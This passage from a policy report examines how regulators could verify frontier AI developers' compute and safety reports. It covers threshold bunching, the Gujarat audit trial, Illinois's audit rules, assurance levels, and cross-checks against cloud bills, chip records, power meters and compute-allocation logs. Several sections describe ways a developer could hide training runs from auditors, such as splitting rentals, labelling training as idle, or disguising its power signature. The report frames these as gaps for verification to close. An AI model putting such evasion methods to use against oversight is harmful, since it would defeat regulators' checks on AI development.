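Firms that are clearly above a threshold can also report inaccurately. In the United States, factories must report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year, and they can often estimate the amount instead of measuring it. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from government air monitors. Factories reported large reductions in their releases, but the monitors did not always record similar reductions.

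An air monitor picks up chemicals from every nearby source, including traffic and factories that do not have to report. A mismatch between its readings and the reported emissions therefore shows that the reports are a poor guide to what is in the air, but it does not show which factory reported a wrong figure.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the numbers. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, the share that begin with the digit d is close to

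log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the figures then start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent numbers tend to use the digits more evenly. The reports on lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, departed from the expected pattern. Rounding and crude estimates can have the same effect, so this test is better for choosing which reports to investigate than for proving that someone lied.

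The test would be almost useless for training compute because it needs hundreds of figures that cover a wide range, and a regulator might receive only a few dozen, mostly between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

Even accurate measurements can mislead if firms know when they will be taken. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied American air monitors that ran only one day in six, on a public schedule. Satellite data from the same areas showed that the air was worse on days when the monitors were off. Local governments issued more pollution warnings on monitored days, so officials who wanted their city to meet the standard may have contributed to the difference.

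Developers can take advantage of a known schedule in the same way. If Norvale knows that evaluators will examine its internal use of AI in October, it can restrict the riskiest uses that month and resume them in November. The evaluators' findings could then be accurate for October but wrong for the rest of the year. Unannounced visits, or logs that cover the whole year, would make this harder.

### Why nobody can test for bunching in AI

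Dharmapala found an excess of 19% over the expected 1,334. If AI developers avoided the 10^26 threshold just as strongly, and ten models would otherwise fall just below it, avoidance would raise that number to about 12. But with an average of ten, chance alone would produce 12 or more about 30% of the time, so the count couldn't show whether developers were avoiding the threshold.

A 19% excess just below the threshold would stand out clearly, at two standard deviations, if about 107 models were expected there. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast is only 81 models in total above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

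Even if there were enough AI models to reveal a cluster just below a threshold, poor data would hide it. Garicano and colleagues showed that the cluster of French firms would be almost impossible to see if firm sizes were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6 (0.5 on a logarithmic scale). Outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.9. Developers' own figures would be more precise, but a company below the American threshold does not have to submit any.

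The French method of comparing two records of the same firm does not have this problem. It would work even for a single developer, as long as the second record was independent and used the same definition.

### Reasons to expect less avoidance in AI

French firms usually grow by a few employees at a time, so many of them have 49 employees at some point. Training compute increases in larger steps. A developer might go from 3 × 10^25 FLOP for one model to 2 × 10^26 for the next and never plan a run close to the threshold.

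Compliance also costs large frontier developers less relative to their size. Dharmapala's estimate of $4 million to $6 million was 5% to 8% of the float of a company at the threshold. The same amount is at most about 1% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which exceeds $500 million. A developer that has already trained one frontier model also saves much less by keeping the next one below the threshold.

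The desire for publicity may have the same effect. A developer that wants investors and customers to think it is at the frontier may want to announce a very large training run, much as a company might accept an audit to win investors' trust. But this motive is unreliable. DeepSeek became famous for how little its training run cost, and Anthropic has drawn attention to how many of its models took less than 10^26 operations.

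### Reasons to expect more

A developer can control its compute far more precisely than a listed company can control its share price. If Norvale plans to use 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP over 120 days, it can cut five days and end up just below the threshold. It would not need a margin like the several million dollars that American companies left.

An AI developer may also lose less by staying below a threshold. A firm that stops at 49 workers loses the work a fiftieth would have done, but a developer that limits pretraining can partly make up for it with better algorithms, distillation or more computation when customers use the model.

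AI developers are also better placed to exploit the rules than a typical French employer. Some French firms seem to have believed that the duties started at 51 employees instead of 50. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run can afford lawyers who know exactly what the threshold is and which work the statute excludes.

The conditions that made under-reporting easy in France mostly exist under the American AI laws too. The correct total is hard to calculate, outsiders cannot see the records, and no official routinely checks the total. But a developer that wrongly stays out of the system breaks the law and risks a fine, whereas a wrong headcount on the French tax form usually cost the employer nothing. The French government also already had a more accurate count from employers' social security filings, while AI developers file nothing comparable with the states.

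For these reasons, the French firms are probably a better guide to how AI developers will behave than the American companies that cut their investment. A developer competing at the frontier has a strong reason to train the model it wants and a much weaker reason to count all of the compute. If it behaves like the French firms, it will keep training larger models while reporting compute just below the threshold, such as 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

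## Whether independent audits make reports more accurate

A second set of records showed that some French employers had understated how many staff they had. An auditor with access to an AI developer's files could similarly check the developer's reports against the underlying records. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by finding too many problems.

### The Gujarat experiment

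Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the ordinary system, each plant hires a certified audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports.

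*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking and analyzing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the audits so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

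With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers changed the system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

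Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors.

| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

If auditors rarely reported a violation where there was none, about a third of the passes under the ordinary system were false (29 out of 85), compared with about 8% under the reformed one. The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For dust and soot from boilers, 73% of the ordinary auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

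Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed system. The reform therefore did not work by attracting more honest firms.

Plants with reformed audits also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits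 may likewise do little to change AI developers' behavior if the penalties are small.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of it. There is some evidence about individual parts, though it does not come from randomized comparisons. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors under the ordinary system also became more accurate after the engineers had checked one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforce each other, because an auditor whose work was not checked could take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and auditors who were not randomly assigned to plants would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

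The reform did not get more plants to file audits. Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the groups did not differ significantly. Some of these plants had closed or claimed to be exempt, while others chose to risk the penalty.

### Rating agencies paid by their clients

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have valuable reputations to lose, but their ratings may still be influenced by who pays them. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies seemed to have more business at stake. Frontier AI auditors might still behave better than small firms selling cheap pollution reports, because they have more valuable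 reputations to lose.

Griffin and Tang (2011), also summarised there, similarly found that within a single agency, the monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Neither study assigned clients at random, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, but they suggest that the conflict of interest also affects large, well-known firms.

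### Illinois's audit rules

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models.

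| | Gujarat, ordinary | Gujarat, reformed | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Who repeats some of the auditor's work | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers | Nobody, as far as the statute requires |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A higher fee in the second year | None |
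| Who receives the full report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer |

Illinois's rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors are much closer to the system that failed in Gujarat than to the one that worked. Its ban on paying for results is useful but does not cover the biggest reward, future work. Suppose Norvale's auditor makes a profit of $300,000 a year and hopes to keep the contract for five years. Losing the contract over a critical first report would cost it $1.2 million in future profit. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same concern and calls for progress by the end of 2026 toward payment models that do not make auditors depend on the companies they audit.

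Illinois does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and a strict limit might leave nobody able to do the work. Auditors in other fields often face such a limit, typically 10% or 15%. Brookings has estimated that California's law, which uses the same thresholds as Illinois's, covers about five to eight companies. Even a firm that audited all eight and had no other clients would get an average of 12.5% of its income from each, which is over a 10% limit.

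Some of Illinois's requirements should help. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says that a signature requirement has improved results in financial auditing. The audit report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor has much better access than any outside reader of a system card, but may struggle to document a problem without keeping notes.

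The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act does not define "internal controls". One auditor might therefore check only who is responsible for each task, while another might test whether those people could stop a release.

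Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so the developer can redact the report before any official reads it. The law allows redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security. The next year's auditor could check whether they were justified, because the audit covers the section of the law that contains the redaction rules.

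That section also contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use, and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would have to check whether Norvale followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but would not have to check whether it reported every incident to the state.

### California's dropped audits and later proposals

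The yearly audits that California dropped from SB 53 would similarly have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Legislators added the audits in 2025, based on recommendations from the governor's expert group, and delayed their start until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed the audits by September to address opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the same committee. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but it was removed from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

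The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in November 2026 to guide California's implementation of SB 53. The report recommends that the state strengthen evaluation and assessment, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. More evaluators would make audits more practical, but SB 53 does not require a developer to hire one.

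Other proposals focus on who may act as an auditor. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that California's legislature passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verification organizations by January 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, would license similar organizations to judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This is a harder test than Illinois's, which mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework. The threat of losing a state or federal license could also deter auditors from approving false reports, but only if somebody checks their work, since Gujarat's auditors needed certification too.

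### Levels of assurance

Audits range from a few weeks of testing one model to permanent inspections with access to the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the auditing institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to trust an audit.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
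| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, staff interviews, samples of training logs | Selective reporting of good test results; policies that staff do not follow | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
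| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with detailed compute accounts | Major hidden training runs and most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

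The cost figures are rough guesses. According to the January 2026 paper, AAL-1 should be the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, while the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

Illinois does not specify a level. Its access rules would allow something like AAL-2, but the statute sets no minimum for how long the auditor works or how many records it samples, so a developer could probably choose a cheaper audit close to AAL-1. Skipping the audit might even save the developer money. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and $3 million for later violations.

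The levels also show why a clean audit can mislead. An AAL-1 auditor might correctly report that Norvale's main product has working safeguards, while Norvale's own staff use a more dangerous model without them. A reader who took the report as a verdict on the whole company would be wrong. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes a model or its filters. Illinois's audits are annual, so *Frontier AI Auditing* would recommend adding measures such as automatic monitoring and a certificate that lapses when its assumptions stop being true.

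### Objections to mandatory audits

Three technology trade groups opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that its audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this argument weak and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Developers have until 2028 to prepare, and auditing firms have little reason to train staff until audits are required.

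Auditors are in short supply. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on a single question, and auditing a whole company should take longer. The Next Web reports that METR's inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided for free. An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company it evaluates for the resources it needs.

Experts also move between companies and the organizations that scrutinize them. By the time *Trust but Verify* was published, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. These moves do not discredit the report. A long ban on auditing a former employer could reduce conflicts of interest, but it could also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing*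 suggests letting a company's recent employees work on narrow technical parts of its audit but not lead it.

The lack of standards makes companies harder to compare. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but *Frontier AI Auditing* says there is no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier AI. Two auditors could therefore honestly reach different conclusions about the same company. A group of evaluators has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers access, independence and conflicts of interest. It does not specify how safe a model must be, but auditors can check whether a company kept a specific promise without such a requirement.

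Gujarat had certified auditors, agreed methods and numerical limits for each pollutant, but 29% of the readings were still false passes. Better standards would not have fixed the auditors' incentives. This weakens the argument for waiting until there are certified auditors and agreed methods.

Leaks are a more serious concern for AI developers than for textile plants. An auditor who reveals details of a training method could help a competitor, especially if both companies use the same auditor. Illinois's rules on note-taking and confidentiality reduce this risk, and companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar terms.

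Technology can protect some tests as well. In August 2026, AVERI and Google described a "double blind" pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini model without showing Google the questions or accessing the model's weights. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. But MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the method still relied on Google at some points and that AVERI published no safety score. The pilot tested only the model's answers, so it does not show how an auditor could inspect training logs or internal emails with the same protection.

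The last objection is that audits become a formality. If Norvale promises in its framework only to "consider" the risk of losing control of a model, it can satisfy an auditor with the minutes of one meeting where the risk was discussed. Compliance audits, like heavy fines, may also encourage developers to make vaguer promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* responds that auditors should choose their own methods and be free to widen an investigation when they find something. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Such a body, which Illinois has not created, could repeat a random sample of audit work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

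### Auditing a framework and auditing a compute figure

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders assess whether a company follows its own framework, which is also the core of Illinois's audit. Such a review could settle the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, because an auditor could ask to see the tier OpenAI assigned to each model and find out whether OpenAI can produce the assessments.

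A compute figure is harder to audit because Illinois's definition of a frontier model, like California's, leaves unclear which work counts toward the total. An auditor with perfect access could confirm how many operations Norvale performed but still be unable to say whether the legal total exceeded 10^26. Developers also do not have to report the total, so the auditor normally has no figure to approve.

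An auditor might still need to check compute indirectly. Suppose Norvale trained one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and then released a second without a transparency report, because it calculated that the second took only 9.5 × 10^25. To decide whether Norvale complied with the rules on transparency reports, the auditor would have to know whether the second model is a frontier model. The auditor could demand the logs as reasonably necessary material or accept a signed statement from Norvale's engineers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors at the lower levels would take claims about compute largely on trust. An auditor could confidently rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size only at AAL-3.

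If the second model were Norvale's only one, Norvale would not have to hire an auditor. Like the Gujarat plants that never filed, it would stay outside the system however honest the auditors were.

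## Checking reports against cloud, chip and power data

When a developer trains a large model, other companies have records of it, even if the developer never hires an auditor. A supplier sold the chips, a cloud company may have rented them out, and a power company supplied the electricity. Regulators with access to these records could check the developer's declared compute against them, as researchers checked French firms' staff numbers against social security filings.

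Compute suits this kind of cross-check because it is measurable and only a few companies have much of it, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. But cloud, chip and power records each cover only part of the calculation.

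| Record | Who holds it | What it can confirm | Must the holder share it under the four AI laws? | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and customer identity checks | Cloud companies | Who paid for how many chip-hours | No | Ordinary business records |
| Chip sales | Chip makers, sellers and buyers | How many chips a company bought | No | Sales records exist; a full registry is a proposal |
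| Chip location | Usually only the owner | Roughly where a chip is | No | Proposal |
| Electricity use | Power companies and data centers | How hard a site is running | No, but EU model providers must document known or estimated energy use | Bills exist; researchers have simulated meters that detect training |
| Satellite images | Image companies and researchers | That a large site exists, and its size | No | Already in use |
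| Workload logs | The developer | What each chip was doing | No | Developers keep logs; outside verification is mostly a proposal |

The United States briefly had a broader rule, Executive Order 14110, which covered large computing clusters as well as large training runs until January 2025. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second, which is 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each. Officials could have compared a developer's account of a training run with a separate report about the cluster.

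### Cloud bills and rented chips

A cloud company knows which customer paid, what type of chip the customer used, and for how long. Suppose Norvale declares to the EU's AI Office that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its cloud bill for the training period covers 15.6 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, those hours yield about 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Norvale would have to show that its utilisation was only 16%, or that most of the hours went to other work. An official could then ask for logs to support its explanation.

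Norvale could keep each bill small by renting through several companies. A cloud company could add the bills together if it checked who controls its customers. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in 2024, but none of the four AI laws requires them for any customer.

Cloud companies are also not fully independent of the developers they serve. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and all three develop their own. A cloud company might be more willing to report a competitor than a customer that spends billions of dollars a year.

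Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is debatable whether to count the chips a cloud company uses to run a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers. The developer earns some revenue from these chips but may not control them, so it may be unable to switch them to research. If the cloud company includes them in its total and the developer leaves them out of its logs, the two records will disagree even though both companies reported honestly.

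A developer that owns its data centers has no cloud bills for them, but its financial accounts can be used to check its spending. Josh You of Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million chips for the whole quarter. This estimate is very rough because prices vary and the total includes other infrastructure. It would still reveal underreporting if a company spent this much and claimed to have only 200,000 chips.

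### Chip sales and location

Chip records would be most useful for ruling out developers with too few chips. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, so reaching 10^26 in a year takes about 7,900 chips, or about 4,000 if they run twice as fast at lower precision. A company with 1,000 chips and no rented ones could not have trained a frontier model in that time. A state with a list of large chip owners could clear most companies without seeing their files and question the rest.

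No complete list of advanced chips exists. Some countries control exports of these chips, so officials have information about certain foreign sales, but a sales record identifies the buyer and not the user. Rahman describes proposals for a registry that would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire a chip.

Chips could also help to prove their location. In one proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the signal takes 4 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. Another proposal is to give chips licenses that expire unless an authority renews them. Rahman notes that current chips lack both mechanisms and that many cannot have them added later, so either would take years to cover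 most of the world's compute.

### Power use and satellite images

Rahman argues that the largest data centers are hard to hide because their size is visible in satellite images and their electricity use is visible to anyone monitoring the power grid. Epoch AI already tracks many of them. A satellite image can confirm that a site exists and give a rough upper limit on its computing power, but it cannot show whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

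Electricity use is a better guide to activity. A chip and its share of the overhead might draw about 1 kilowatt during training. Norvale's 15.6 million chip-hours would then use about 15.6 gigawatt-hours, compared with 6.2 for a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the same chips at the same utilisation. The EU requires providers to document energy use, so officials could compare the documented figure with the declared compute and with the electricity bill, if they could get it.

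A fast enough power meter can also help distinguish training from other work. During training, chips alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second and gives the site's power use a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or slow down, so a detector that looks for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

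*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from sonar that follows a drifting signal. In simulations with five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training and raised false alarms in 1% of recordings of customer use. The power meter needs to take only two readings a second and can be outside the operator's control. But a day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that only serves customers.

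Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to disguise training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

The main weakness is that the data came from a model of a data center, not a real one. The method also detects a regular cycle, so other machines with a similar cycle can set it off. And it would not catch a developer that trains openly but miscounts. If Norvale admits that a building is for training, the meter can help confirm when a run started and stopped, but officials would still need the number of chips, their precision and their utilisation.

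Sensors closer to the chip give more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite a probe clamped around a chip's power cables that distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. They also cite a method that uses the chip's own activity counters. It was 98.2% accurate, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also used measurements from a real Nvidia H200 chip. These methods are more developed than the outside meter, but installing probes throughout a data center with 100,000 chips would be a much larger job.

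### Compute allocation disclosures

A developer's own workload log is the most detailed record of what its chips did. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed *verified compute allocation disclosures*, in which a company reports how it divides its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presented them as a first step toward slowing AI development. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how the disclosures would work.

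1. The company logs every workload, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, the log also includes the code and data, plus links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer use, it includes the model and whether the conversation later went into training.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and classifies the work. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because of spares, breakdowns or new equipment that was not yet running.
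3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that it classified as not advancing capabilities.
4. The auditor verifies the disclosure. As Lifland explains, this means checking both that the visible compute follows the claimed division and that the company has no other compute hidden elsewhere.

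The random sample in the third step would usually catch large misclassifications but miss small ones. If 10% of the compute in the sampled category had gone to capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects, drawn in proportion to compute, would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the share were 1%, the chance would fall to 26%. To recognize such a project, the auditor would have to compare the company's description with the code, because a misleading description could make the project look harmless.

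Dean and Larsen give an example of a disclosure.

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% |

Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that the basic version of their proposal is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then, but this estimate is untested. In the proposal's blog edition, they wrote that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

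Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using outside compute without logging it and misclassifying research. Both can happen without an explicit lie, for example if staff get used to choosing the more convenient label, so Dean and Larsen want companies to state specifically that they are doing neither. They also suggest including the disclosures in SB 53 frameworks at first, which could lead executives and directors to check the figures more carefully before publishing them.

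The proposal would need changes before regulators could use it for reporting thresholds. A company's percentages don't show its total compute, and a threshold applies to each model separately. The proposed log records which model answered each customer, but it does not require a model label for research jobs, which include training. An auditor could try to trace each job to a model through its code and data, but it would be simpler to label every training job with the model it contributed to.

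### Anthropic's figures for July 2026

Anthropic published a much simpler breakdown in September 2026. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). By EconoTimes' reading, AI-driven research accounted for about 12%. The 6% for safety is unrelated to Dean and Larsen's 6% error.

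Anthropic's percentage also has a different base from those in Dean and Larsen's example. In the example, research that does not improve capabilities takes 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute (4 out of 68). A company could truthfully publish either number, so to compare companies, readers need to know the base each one uses and how it classifies work that improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen count such work as capabilities research, but a company might count it as safety.

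If auditors' estimates could be off by 6% of all compute, auditors couldn't verify a reported safety share of 4%, because the true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

Anthropic's figures also cover only eight days. A company that chose the dates in advance could schedule more safety work for them, much as American cities may have tried to keep their air cleaner on monitored days. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but regular disclosures would make such scheduling harder. An outside check would also help, but Anthropic dropped the one METR had planned.

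### A worked reconciliation

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Norvale could have trained an unreported model. Purchase and rental records show that Norvale had 100,000 chips for the whole year, or 876 million chip-hours.

| Norvale's logs for the year | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 350 |
| Research and training | 393 |
| Idle | 80 |
| Unexplained | 53 |
| Total available | 876 |

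The unexplained hours are about 6% of the total, the error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. To find out how much training they could hide, start with the speed of all the chips together at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

At that speed, the chips reach 10^26 operations in 29 days and about 1.26 × 10^27 in a year. Six percent of the yearly total is 7.6 × 10^25. The gap is therefore too small to hide a whole frontier model under the American definition, but it could hide a model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

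Even the American result depends on numerical precision. If the unexplained work used 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, the chips could have performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations in the same hours. The auditor would need to know the chips' fastest mode as well as how many chips there were.

A fixed percentage also becomes less useful as companies grow.

| Chips | Compute in a year | Unexplained 6% | Compared with the American threshold |
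|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.26 × 10^27 | 7.6 × 10^25 | Below |
| 132,000 | 1.67 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1.26 × 10^28 | 7.6 × 10^26 | Over seven times as much |

A developer could realistically have a million chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing power equals that of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025. An auditor would have to account for more than 99.2% of a year's compute at a company with a million chips to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations.

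Most unexplained hours probably have innocent causes, such as crashed jobs or faulty logging. The pattern of gaps can help distinguish these from a hidden training run. Random faults would leave small gaps across many machines, while secret training would more likely leave a block of thousands of chips missing from the logs for weeks.

The auditor should also check the idle hours, because a company could label secret training as idle time. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, a chip accounts for about 250 watts of overhead when idle and roughly 1,000 watts during training. If Norvale's 80 million idle hours had gone to training, the site would have drawn about 7 megawatts more on average, on top of a total somewhat below 100 megawatts. The auditor could detect a difference of this size from the electricity bill if they knew how much power the rest of the work normally used.

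This reconciliation can detect only work missing from the logs. If Norvale logged all its training but left the hours spent generating synthetic data out of a model's total, the chip-hours would still match, and the dispute would be about which hours count toward that total.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The most useful logs are also the most sensitive, because they can include employees' names, customers' conversations and the code for unreleased models. Dean and Larsen's log leaves out the transcripts of customers whose data the company has promised not to keep. This protects those customers but gives the auditor less evidence about what they used the model for.

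*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that sits on every connection between a data center and the outside world. The device calculates a *hash* of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change. The hashes and the original data later go to a secure cluster that the verifier trusts, but the verifier does not see the data directly. Officials could then check that a company had not altered its records, without reading customers' messages. The design focuses on models answering customers, and people could still hide information in the text they send to the model.

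Trade secrets are easier to protect if the auditor reports only which models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If a company insists on redactions, the auditor can at least say what kind of evidence is missing. After its work at Anthropic, METR did this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Cloud companies already hold some of this information under contracts with their customers. A law could require them to share only each customer's identity and total chip-hours, which would reveal much less than a copy of the logs and would be enough for a first comparison with developers' reports.

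### Foreign data centers

A developer can rent chips in another country, where a state agency in California or New York may have no practical way to demand records or inspect a site. Satellite images would show a large data center there, but not which company used it. If Norvale rented 20,000 chips abroad and left them out of its inventory, its domestic logs could still match its domestic chips.

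One answer is to make outside oversight a condition of getting the chips. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a standing role for third-party overseers when American AI technology goes abroad. The consulting firm discloses an interest in this idea, because it helped design controls for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The paper leaves open who would accredit the overseers, how to manage their conflicts of interest and who would be liable for their mistakes.

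### How close workload verification is to use

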